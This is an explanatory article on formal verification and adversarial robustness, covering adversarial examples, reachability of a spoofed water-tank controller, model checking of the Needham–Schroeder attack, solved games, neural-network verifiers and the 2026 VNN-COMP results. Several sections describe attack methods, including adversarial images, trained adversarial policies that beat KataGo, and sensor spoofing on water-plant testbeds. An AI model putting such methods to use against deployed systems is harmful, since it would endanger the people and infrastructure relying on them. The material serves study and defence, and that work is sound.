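# Formal Verification of Safety Margins: Can a Mapped State Space Rule Out Adversarial Inputs?

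## The question and the terms it needs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as specified for every input or condition within a stated range. Testing checks only some of these cases, while a proof covers them all, including the ones nobody thought to test. Engineers have therefore long used formal verification on circuits, compilers and cryptographic protocols, where one rare fault can be expensive. More recently, researchers have applied it to neural networks, largely because these are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which are hard to rule out by testing.

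The weakness is the *adversarial example*, an input chosen by an opponent that is close to an ordinary one but makes the system fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, dates the first demonstrations on spam filters to 2004. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The researchers took pictures that a network classified correctly and used an optimisation program to search for the smallest pixel change that would produce a different label. They found such a change, hard for a person to see, for every picture they tried on every network they studied.

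In that work, a network classifying handwritten digits was still right 51% of the time under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to 0%. So failures lay very close to ordinary inputs, and random noise mostly missed them.

Adversarial inputs remain a problem after a decade of work. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found that slightly altered pictures made with attack methods about ten years old still mislead commercial models of 2026. A proof might rule out such inputs if testing misses them. When does a proof, or a complete map of everything a system can do, justify confidence that no adversarial input lies close to a given input?

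### The form of a guarantee

Nearly every result in this field has the form *for every x in a set X, property P holds of f(x)*, where *f* is the system and *x* is an input to it. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write this as x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, where Y is the set of acceptable outputs. For an image classifier, X is usually the set of all pictures within distance ε of a given picture x₀, and Y is the set of outputs in which the right label scores highest.

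Researchers must choose a measure of distance, and a common choice is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, they often allow each value to move by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. Such changes are tiny to the eye, but each picture has 3,072 values, and each value can take up to 17 settings within the limit. That allows up to 17³⁰⁷² versions of a picture, a number with about 3,780 digits, which is far too many to test one at a time.

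The changes that the opponent is assumed able to make form the *perturbation set*. The *specification* is the precise statement of what must hold and for which inputs, so it fixes both X and P. The *safety margin* is how far an input or a state can move before the system fails, in a stated measure of distance. For a classifier, Liu and colleagues' formula for it is the distance from x₀ to the nearest input that breaks the property:

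margin(x₀) = min { ‖x − x₀‖ : f(x) ∉ Y }

A proof that covers everything within ε of x₀ therefore shows that the margin is greater than ε. It leaves open by how much.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such statements. It is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it proves every true property in its scope. Many useful verifiers are sound but not complete. They replace the exact set of possible outputs, which is hard to compute, with a larger, simpler set that contains it. If the larger set lies inside Y, so does the exact set, and the property is proved. If the larger set extends outside Y, the exact set may still lie inside Y, so the verifier has to return "unknown". When a verifier proves that no input in the perturbation set causes failure, the result is called a *certificate*.

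The opposite defect, unsoundness, is more dangerous. An attack program searches for a *counterexample*, an input in X that breaks the property. If someone turns it into a verifier, it reports that the property holds whenever the search finds nothing. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that this verifier is complete, because when the property holds there is no counterexample to find and the program always gives the right answer. It is not sound, because it gives the same answer when a counterexample exists but the search was too weak to find it. A counterexample proves that the property fails, but an unsuccessful search needs further argument to show that the property holds.

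Vassilev and colleagues describe how defences for neural networks have passed their inventors' tests and then fallen to stronger attacks. In one case, researchers got past 13 defences by designing attacks to fit each one. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, treat accuracy measured under attack as only an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack, not yet invented, could lower the measured accuracy.

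### Systems that run over time

Unlike a classifier, which answers once, a pump controller or an autopilot acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. The *state space* of such a system is the set of all conditions it can be in, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states it passes through over time. The *reachable set* contains every state that some allowed trajectory can arrive at. If no failure state is in the reachable set, the system is safe for the period the calculation covers, which may be unlimited.

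The tutorial *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) explains reachability calculation by contrasting it with simulation. A simulation follows the single trajectory that results from one starting state and one series of disturbances. A reachability calculation starts with a whole set of states and, at each step, computes every state that any allowed disturbance could produce from those reached so far. This takes far more computation than one simulation, but it covers the trajectories of all possible simulations. The disturbances come from what the tutorial calls a "pre-specified bounded set of admissible input values", which is an input to the calculation, not a result of it.

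### A tank, worked through

As an example, a water tank has levels from 0 to 10. It starts at 5, and it fails if it runs dry at 0 or overflows at 10. At each step, a controller reads a level sensor. If the reading is below 5, the pump adds one unit of water; otherwise it drains one.

With an accurate sensor, the reachable set is {4, 5}. When the tank is at 5, the sensor reads 5, so the pump drains it to 4. When the tank is at 4, the sensor reads 4, so the pump fills it back to 5.

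Suppose an opponent can shift each reading by up to 2 units in either direction. At level 5 the reading can be anywhere from 3 to 7, so the controller may add or drain, and the tank can go to 6 or 4. At 6 the reading can be as low as 4, so the tank can rise to 7. At 7 the reading is at least 5, so the pump must drain. Similarly, the tank can fall from 4 to 3 and then to 2, where the reading is at most 4 and the pump must add. No other levels can be reached, so the reachable set is 2 to 7 and the tank is safe against this opponent.

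The same reasoning works for any whole-number shift *k*. The lowest level at which the opponent can still make the pump drain is 5 − k, so the tank can fall to 4 − k. The highest level at which the opponent can still make it add is 4 + k, so the tank can rise to 5 + k. (The run stops if it reaches 0 or 10.)

| Largest shift in the reading | Levels the tank can reach | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 and 5 | safe |
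| 1 | 3 to 6 | safe |
| 2 | 2 to 7 | safe |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | safe |
| 4 | 0 to 9 | can run dry |
| 5 | 0 to 10 | can run dry or overflow |

In the attack with a shift of up to 4, the opponent holds the reading at 5. The controller therefore keeps draining the tank, and the true level falls one unit per step from 5 to 0. The shift has to grow as the water falls, from 0 at the first step to 4 at the last. An opponent limited to a shift of 3 can get the tank down to level 1 but no lower, because the highest possible reading there is 4, and the pump starts to fill the tank at that reading.

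Random testing would probably miss this failure. Suppose a tester picks each shift uniformly at random from the whole numbers −4 to 4 and runs the tank for five steps. The chance that the tank runs dry is 5/9 × 4/9 × 3/9 × 2/9 × 1/9, or about 1 in 492. A hundred such runs would include no failures roughly four times out of five.

The map is complete and correct in every row of the table, and a reader could check it by hand in a few minutes. Yet the tank is safe in the row for 3 and unsafe in the row for 4, because the assumption about the opponent, and nothing else, has changed. The map shows that the safety margin, the smallest shift that can cause a failure, is exactly 4. More work on the map won't establish whether anyone can shift the reading by 4, because that depends on wiring, passwords and people.

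### Three questions for any guarantee

The tank example raises three questions about each kind of evidence. Is the verified model the system that runs? Does the set include everything an opponent can do? Does the property capture what people want?

A mathematical proof always concerns a model. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *Software Testing and Analysis*, define verification as a check of consistency between two descriptions. In a proof about the tank, these are the specification and a mathematical model of the pump and its controller, and the real pump may not behave as the model does. The *implementation gap* is the difference between the verified model and the system that runs. For neural networks, this gap starts with arithmetic. Szász and colleagues note that proofs usually concern a network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas a computer rounds, and the result of rounding depends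 on the order of the operations. In standard double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 if the machine works from left to right, and 1 if it does the subtraction first.

In physical systems the gap can be cruder. The Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri was enclosed by a ring-shaped rock wall on a levelled mountaintop. Pumps filled it from below, and it had no spillway. In December 2005 the pumps overfilled it, the wall gave way, and the whole reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), an investigation for the federal energy regulator, records that the top of the wall stood at 1,599 feet as built. The rock beneath it had since settled, and a survey in 2004 put the lowest point at 1,596.99 feet. A proof that took the height from the drawings would have described a reservoir two feet deeper than the one in use. The level instruments also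 gave false readings, as the tank's sensor did, but without an opponent. The pipe that housed them was not firmly anchored to the concrete, so it came loose and they read low.

A limit on the size of the shift may be the wrong kind of limit when there is an opponent. Researchers have run attacks much like the one on the tank against small working water plants built for security experiments. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes one that freezes a level reading at 790 millimetres while the real tank drains, which can leave a pump running dry until it overheats. *Investigation of Cyber Attacks on a Water Distribution System* (2019) reports one that made a tank overflow. The attacker changed a reading from 48% to 40% and held it there, and the controller treated the tank as very low and let water in. The error began at 8 percentage points and grew as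 the water rose. A model that limits readings to within 10 points of the true level would have covered only the start of this attack, although the rest took the attacker no extra effort.

Opponents can also tamper with equipment other than the sensor. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes 36 attacks on a water-treatment testbed, one of which both falsified a level reading and switched off a pump. The map of the tank allows for false sensor readings but assumes the pump works correctly, so it has no row for that attack.

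Control theorists have tried defining the set differently. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) gives conditions under which a system stays safe whatever the attacked sensors report, but the conditions depend on how many sensors the attacker controls. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) bounds the states that an attack can force on the system, given a chosen attack detector. This limit is reasonable only if the attacker wants to avoid setting off the alarm. Both approaches are better than guessing a number, but somebody still has to find out how many sensors an attacker could reach, or how much the attacker cares about being noticed.

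The property can be wrong even when the model and the set are right. Pezzè and Young use *validation* to mean comparing a description with people's actual needs, which no proof does. If the tank's specification had been "the sensor never reads 0 or 10", it would hold even on the run that empties the tank, because the opponent can keep every reading at 4 or 5. The original property, that the level never reaches 0 or 10, is also inadequate, because a pump that is permanently switched off satisfies it without supplying any water.

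For image classifiers, Szász and colleagues formalise the property that every picture near x₀ gets the same label the network gives x₀. A network that mistakes a cat for a truck, and keeps doing so under every small change to the picture, satisfies this property. Researchers therefore usually report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at a given perturbation size.

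## Checking every state: protocols and board games

The tank has so few states that a reader can list them by hand. In *model checking*, a program does the same for larger finite models by exploring every state they can reach. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the USA, and Joseph Sifakis in France, founded the field independently in 1981. In *Model Checking*, their lecture for the 2007 Turing Award, they say the method is useful to engineers as well as logicians because, if a property fails, it produces a run of the system that shows where the problem comes from.

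### How the search works

The simplest version is *explicit-state* model checking, which stores each state separately. It needs a set of start states and a transition rule, which gives every state that can follow a given one. The program then works like this:

1. Put the start states in a queue and on a list of visited states.
2. Take the next state from the queue. If it breaks the property, stop.
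3. Otherwise, use the transition rule to work out every state that can come next. Add any new ones to the queue and the list, with a note of the state that led to them.
4. Go back to step 2, unless the queue is empty.

If the search stops at a bad state, following the notes back to a start state gives the counterexample. For the tank with a shift of up to 4, the counterexample is the run 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, which random testing would hit about once in 492 tries. With a shift of up to 3, the queue is empty after eight states, so the tank is safe. This holds for runs of any length because the tank can't move from any of those eight states to a state outside them.

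The number of states grows very quickly with the size of the system. Each state of the whole system is a combination of the states of its parts, so the numbers multiply. One tank has 11 levels, two tanks have 121 combinations of levels, ten have about 26 billion, and twenty have about 7 × 10²⁰. This is the *state explosion problem*, and much of the research on model checking since 1981 has been on ways to get around it.

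*Abstraction* merges states whose differences probably don't matter for the property being checked. One merged state can lead to another if any state in the first can lead to any state in the second. The merged model can therefore do everything the original can, and usually some things the original can't. If no run of the merged model breaks the property, no run of the original does either. But a counterexample in the merged model may be *spurious*, meaning the original has no such run.

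Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, give the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The property to check is that the light always returns to red. Suppose the abstraction merges green and yellow into one state, "go". Green leads to yellow, so "go" can lead to itself, and the merged light can stay there for ever, which the real light can't do.

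Their method replays each counterexample on the original model. If the replay reaches the end, the error is real. Otherwise, the method splits the merged state where the replay failed and checks the new model. For the traffic light, one split separates green from yellow again, and the property holds.

The researchers tried this on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, each of which stores one bit, allowing up to 2⁵⁰⁰ (about 10¹⁵⁰) combinations. Two existing model checkers couldn't handle the design, but the new method found a subtle error in it after three rounds of refinement. How well the method works depends on the design. Finding the smallest adequate merged model is computationally very hard, so the program uses a reasonable one instead, and in the worst case the refinement leads back to the original model.

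### The Needham–Schroeder protocol

Security protocols are good subjects for model checking because they are short, yet an opponent can interfere with them in many ways. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two network users confirm each other's identity. Needham, Michael Burrows and Martín Abadi published a proof about it in 1989. Gavin Lowe broke the protocol 17 years after it appeared. Lowe (1996), in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, calls the 1989 proof incorrect and explains how the model checker FDR can find the attack.

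The protocol uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message for a user but only that user can decrypt it. It has three messages, not counting the steps that fetch the keys. A sends B a fresh random number and A's name, encrypted for B. B replies with A's number and a fresh random number of B's own, encrypted for A. A then returns B's number, encrypted for B. Only B could have read the first message and only A could have read the second, so each seems to have good reason to believe the other is really there.

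Lowe's model contained one A, one B and an intruder, and A and B had one random number each. The intruder could intercept any message, replay it, decrypt anything encrypted for the intruder, and write new messages using any numbers learned so far. Lowe also made the intruder an ordinary user of the network, so that A might start a perfectly honest conversation with the intruder. FDR confirmed that nobody could pose as B to A. It also found a run in which the intruder poses as A to B:

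| Step | Sender | Receiver | Content | Encrypted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | intruder | A's number, A's name | intruder |
| 2 | intruder, posing as A | B | A's number, A's name | B |
| 3 | B | A, but the intruder intercepts it | A's number, B's number | A |
| 4 | intruder | A | the message from step 3, unopened | A |
| 5 | A | intruder | B's number | intruder |
| 6 | intruder, posing as A | B | B's number | B |

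B has now completed the protocol, apparently with A, although A never tried to contact B. The intruder did not have to break any encryption, because A decrypted the crucial message, which looked exactly like the reply A was expecting from the intruder.

Lowe repaired the protocol by adding B's name to the second message. In step 4, A would then see B's name where the intruder's should be, and would stop. FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol in the small model. These checks typically took less than two minutes each.

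A real network has many users who run the protocol many times, but FDR had checked only one run each by one A and one B. Lowe proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would also work on the small one. An intruder who poses as A to B in a large network has to return B's number to finish the run. B sent that number encrypted for A, so the intruder can't read it and needs A to decrypt it in another run. The repaired message contains B's name, so A will accept it only in a run that A started with B. The attack therefore needs only those two runs, which both fit in the small model. In this case A really was trying to reach B, so nobody has been deceived. Lowe dealt similarly with an intruder who poses as B, and showed that several intruders working together can do no more than one.

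The search was needed to find the attack, and a general argument was needed to extend the security result from the small model to systems of any size. Lowe also had to include a dishonest registered user in the small model. Otherwise, step 1 could not have happened and the search would have missed this attack.

The proof still depends on assumptions about encryption. Paulson (2022) explains in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that researchers in this field assume perfect encryption because no protocol could be secure without it and they are looking for attacks that bypass it. Lowe assumed that an intruder can't guess keys or alter an encrypted message, but pointed out that the second assumption can fail. With a common technique called cipher block chaining, an intruder can sometimes split an encrypted message into smaller valid ones, and the proof then no longer applies. Backes, Pfitzmann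 and Waidner (2008) later proved the repaired protocol secure against active attacks without assuming perfect encryption, provided it uses standard methods that are provably secure.

### Solved games

Lowe had to decide what an intruder could do, and might have left something out. In a board game, the rules specify every move an opponent can make, so solved games are the clearest example of what a complete map can guarantee.

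Checkers, or draughts, has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Their program has an explicit strategy for either colour that never loses, however strong or strange the opponent is, even if the opponent has studied the program for years.

The proof combined two searches. The team worked backwards from the end of the game to compute the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion positions. They also searched forwards from the start for lines of play that reach these positions. The forward search took roughly 10¹⁴ steps, so the two searches together covered less than a millionth of all positions.

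They could skip the rest because they only had to prove that one strategy never loses. Such a strategy needs an answer to every move by the opponent, but only one answer to each. If there are *b* possible moves on each turn and the game lasts *d* turns, there are about *bᵈ* lines of play, and in the best case the proof needs only about *b*^(*d*/2) of them. As a result, checkers is only *weakly solved*. The guarantee applies to a player who follows the strategy from the start, and someone who takes over a game halfway through may be in a position that the proof does not cover.

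The computation could also have gone wrong. It had run almost continuously on dozens of computers since 1989, and Schaeffer and colleagues worried about bugs and data-copying errors. They checked all the results for consistency, and others independently verified some of them. They also argue that a single error 40 moves into the game would almost certainly not change the overall result. Such an error is therefore less of a concern for the verdict that checkers is a draw than for a program that plays from the data, because an opponent who found a wrong entry could steer the game towards it.

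Chess has somewhere between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, and only its endings have complete maps. Programs build these *tablebases* backwards from checkmate. A position is won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. revoof's Lichess announcement, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, describes a set that covers all 423,836,835,667,331 positions with seven pieces in 18.4 terabytes. In one of them, White can force a win but needs 1,034 half-moves to reach the first winning capture. The same position is a draw if the specification includes the tournament rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

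There are about 90 times as many positions with eight pieces. Lichess' *Op1*, a later announcement, describes 63 tebibytes of tables covering 1.3% of them and says that full tables are "not on the horizon". The tables cover positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's path. Neither of those pawns can promote before a capture, so every move leads either to another position in the tables or to a seven-piece position with a known result. The builders could therefore leave out the other 98.7% without introducing errors.

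Leaving out moves, however, can introduce errors. In chess, a pawn that reaches the far side usually becomes a queen, but the player may choose a rook, bishop or knight. To solve one common type of eight-piece ending, with a rook and three pawns against a rook and a pawn, a program must first solve 175 other endings. If it considered only queens, it would need to solve only 8. Positions that call for another piece are rare, but the table would get some results wrong. A map of a state space that omits an unlikely move by the opponent can be wrong for the same reason.

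### Go without a map

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, far too many for such methods. The strongest programs learn by playing against themselves and search a small number of continuations before each move. KataGo, released in 2019, is the strongest publicly available program and plays far better than any human. Many professionals have used it for practice and analysis.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect its internals. The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while KataGo was behind on points. This attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers gave KataGo a simple rule against early passing, the attack lost all 1,000 games.

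They then trained an attacker against this repaired version, which exposed a more serious weakness. In the *cyclic attack*, KataGo builds a large ring of stones, fails to detect that the ring is in danger, and loses all of it at once. The attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on good home hardware, the attack still won 72% of 50 games.

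The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo badly misjudges one kind of position. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time.

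The attacker made only legal moves and used no small perturbations, yet the weakness was as hard to find by ordinary testing as the ones in image classifiers. KataGo's training games are in effect an enormous series of tests against a very strong opponent, and its users had added several years of testing. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games in the middle of a cyclic attack. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network. After further training, the attacker was winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks that had more of this training, along with two other defences. One put an attacker and a defender through nine rounds of training against each other. The other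 was a new Go program that used a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in KataGo's design. The table gives the results, along with one from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same work by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Program attacked | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
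| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of the same training | new cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| the same | the same | 65,536 | 27% |
| the same | "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | new cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | new cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| the same | cyclic, by the ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
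| Vision transformer | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help, because attacks needed more computing power and some stopped working when the defender searched more. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions. But that attacker had needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train its opponent. Most of the successful attacks were also variations on the same ring, which amateurs can easily learn to defend against.

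Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. They may be right, but their results show how hard this would be to confirm. With enough search, the defenders in the nine-round experiment usually beat every attacker they had trained against, but generally lost to the next one. A low win rate for the attacker shows only that the attacks tried so far do badly, whereas the checkers proof also covers attacks that nobody has tried.

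Later work has reduced the effort of searching for such weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, presents MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which a game-playing program fails and does not require training an attacker. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports that an opponent who could take away some legal moves seriously harmed programs that had learned by self-play, even in a simple form of poker with six states. In one family of poker games, this opponent's advantage over removing moves at random grew from 2.2 times at 50 states to 4.8 times at 5,531. A computer can list 5,531 states in an instant, but a solution computed under the normal rules assumes that every legal move is available, which is not true against this opponent.

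### How far listing can go

Image classifiers have too many possible inputs to list. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels and 3,072 values. If each value can move up or down by as many as 8 steps, the picture has 17³⁰⁷² versions, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰.

A table with as many entries as checkers has positions could cover every combination of changes to just 16 of the image's 3,072 values, or about five of its 1,024 pixels. A table with as many entries as Go has states could cover 139 values, or 46 pixels. A computer a million times faster would add only five values to either figure. Even if the opponent could move each value by only a single step, there would be about 10^1,466 versions of the image, still too many to check.

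The shortcut that worked for checkers isn't available for pictures either. In a game, the player with the strategy makes half the moves, and the proof needs only one good choice for each. With a picture, the opponent chooses all 3,072 values, and the classifier has no choices that could shorten the proof. A proof about pictures therefore has to use the idea behind the merged traffic light, treating a huge number of inputs as one set and showing that the classifier labels all of them correctly.

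## Proofs that cover every input in a region

A verifier handles a whole region of inputs at once by following the structure of the neural network, a series of layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer before by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through an *activation function*. The most common one in this field is the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The last layer gives each label a score, and the network outputs the label with the highest score.

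To prove that a classifier picks the correct label for every input in a region, it is enough to show that the correct label's score minus each other label's score stays above zero there. This difference between outputs is called the *classification margin*, and it is distinct from the safety margin, which is a distance between inputs.

Verification then means finding the smallest classification margin in the region and checking its sign. Finding that minimum exactly is NP-hard, so verifiers begin with a *lower bound*, a number that the margin provably never falls below. If the bound is positive, the property holds. Otherwise, the verifier has to do more computation or return "unknown".

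### Intervals and straight lines

The method that needs the least computation is *interval bound propagation*. It goes through the network layer by layer, replacing each number with a range that contains every value the number can take. If each input to a unit can change by up to δ in either direction, the unit's weighted sum can change by up to δ times the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

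As an example, take a very small network with one input, *x*, which can be anywhere from −1 to 1. Its classification margin is

m(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

The first ReLU term lies between 0 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic therefore puts the margin between 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5 and 0.5 + 2 − 0 = 2.5. The lower end is negative, so this does not prove the region safe, although the margin is never below 0.5. The lower end combines the first term's lowest value, which occurs at x = −1, with the second term's highest value, which occurs at x = 1, and no single input gives both.

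A *linear relaxation* avoids this by bounding each ReLU with straight lines in *x* instead of constants. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. The other term needs no approximation: x + 1 is never negative here, so ReLU(x + 1) is simply x + 1. Putting these together gives

m(x) ≥ 0.5 + (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = 0.5 + (x + 1)/2

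The right-hand side is smallest at *x* = −1, where it equals 0.5. That is positive, so the property holds for every *x* in the range.

The same step works for any ReLU. If its total *z* can range from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 serves as a lower one. CROWN, a method published in 2018, starts from the outputs and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with one of these lines until only a linear function of the input is left. The minimum of such a function is easy to find. If each of the *n* values in a picture x₀ can move by ε, the lowest value of a·x + c is

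a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)

The choice of slope can decide whether the proof succeeds. Suppose the margin is 0.25 + ReLU(x) − x/2, again for *x* from −1 to 1. A slope of 0 gives the bound 0.25 − x/2, which falls to −0.25 at x = 1. A slope of 1 gives 0.25 + x/2, which falls to −0.25 at x = −1. A slope of ½ gives 0.25 everywhere, which proves the property. A later version, α-CROWN, starts with some choice of slopes and improves them in small steps, much as training improves a network's weights.

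### Splitting into cases

Even the best lines are often too loose in a large network because the errors build up from layer to layer. *Branch and bound* deals with this by splitting the problem into smaller ones and bounding each separately.

In the first example, plain intervals work once the range is split at x = 0. On the left half, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(x + 1) is at least 0, so the margin is at least 0.5. On the right half, ReLU(x + 1) is at least 1 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so the margin is again at least 0.5. Together, the two proofs cover the whole range.

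If a piece still has a negative bound, the verifier splits it again. It also runs the network on particular inputs to check whether any of them violates the property. Suppose the constant in the example is −0.25 instead of 0.5. The linear bound is now −0.25 at x = −1, which alone doesn't show whether the property holds. But running the network at x = −1 also gives a margin of −0.25, so this input is a counterexample, and no amount of splitting could have led to a proof.

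Splitting the input region works well for networks with only a few inputs. For pictures, verifiers usually split on the ReLUs instead. One case assumes that a ReLU's total is negative, so its output is zero, and the other assumes that the total is positive, so its output equals the total. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no approximation. Once every ReLU is fixed this way, the whole problem is linear and standard software can solve it exactly. The method is complete, but *n* undecided ReLUs can lead to 2ⁿ cases. In practice, good bounds settle many cases without further splitting, and a ReLU whose total cannot change sign within the region never needs to be split.

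Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, was an early exact solver of this kind. It extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, to networks with ReLUs. It allowed some ReLUs to have the wrong output, corrected them one by one, and split into cases only when the corrections kept failing. Its best-known test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, so a solver that split on every ReLU would face about 10⁹⁰ cases.

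Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) recall in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks on these networks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In 2026, three tools each settled all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

Other exact methods give each undecided ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1 and pass the problem to commercial optimisation software. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured safety margins by running complete verifiers at several radii to narrow down the largest one at which each picture was provably safe.

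They did this for 12 small networks that classify handwritten digits. In 11 of them, the margins were consistent with a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of large values. They found no significant difference in margins between the pictures used in training and new ones. Margins tended to agree between networks, but sometimes a picture that was easy to attack on one network needed a much larger change on another. For some networks trained on CIFAR-10 or German traffic signs, complete verification took too long to give a precise distribution.

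### Lipschitz certificates

*Lipschitz certification* needs no bounds on individual units. A function has Lipschitz constant *L* if its output never changes by more than *L* times the distance its input moves. Suppose the classification margin at a picture x₀ is m(x₀), and *L* is a Lipschitz constant for the margin. Within distance ε of the picture, the margin can then fall by at most L × ε. The label is therefore safe if

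m(x₀) > L × ε

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, applies this check to every rival label, using a separate constant for each. The constants come from the *spectral norm* of each layer, which is the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a change in its input. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so the product of the layers' norms is a safe value for *L*.

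This value is often much too large, as the first example shows. At *x* = 0 the margin is 1.5, and its slope is never steeper than 1, so the check with L = 1 succeeds at radius 1 because 1.5 > 1. But the first layer copies *x* into two units, which stretches changes by √2, and the second subtracts one unit from the other, which can stretch them by √2 again. The product is 2, so the check fails at radius 1 because 1.5 < 2, and it succeeds only for radii below 0.75. Yet the label is safe at any radius, because the margin is at least 0.5 for every *x*. The product would be accurate only if the changes leaving the first layer lay along the direction that the second layer stretches most, and here the two directions are at right angles.

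The method's advantage is speed, because the constants need computing only once and each picture then takes one run of the network and a few comparisons. According to Murray, a check takes milliseconds, and the most recent work applies the method to models with billions of parameters (the numbers set by training). Network size is therefore less of an obstacle than it is for branch and bound. However, a certificate for a very large model may cover only a tiny region if the constant is large, so researchers usually train networks specially to keep the constant small.

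Murray measures distance by the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, rather than by the largest change to any value. Radii in the two measures can't be compared directly. The standard radius in Murray's CIFAR-10 tests is 0.141, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Within that radius, an opponent can change a single value by about 36 steps out of 255, or all 3,072 values equally by less than one step each.

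Some networks are designed to have a small Lipschitz constant. SortNet, whose constant is at most 1, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value can change by up to 8 steps. This is the highest figure at that radius among the results compared in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), where the best ReLU network reaches 35.84%. At 2 steps, the best ReLU network does better, with 65.08% compared with SortNet's 56.94%.

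### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, a verification competition held every year since 2020, is the broadest comparison of these tools. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, which the organisers ran on cloud computers of equal cost. Each task, or *instance*, consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and scored nothing for running out of time or returning "unknown".

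The main part, called the regular track, had 3,373 instances in 24 groups called benchmarks. The table shows the four highest-scoring tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool entered for comparison.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total settled | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 79% |
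| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 78% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 46% |

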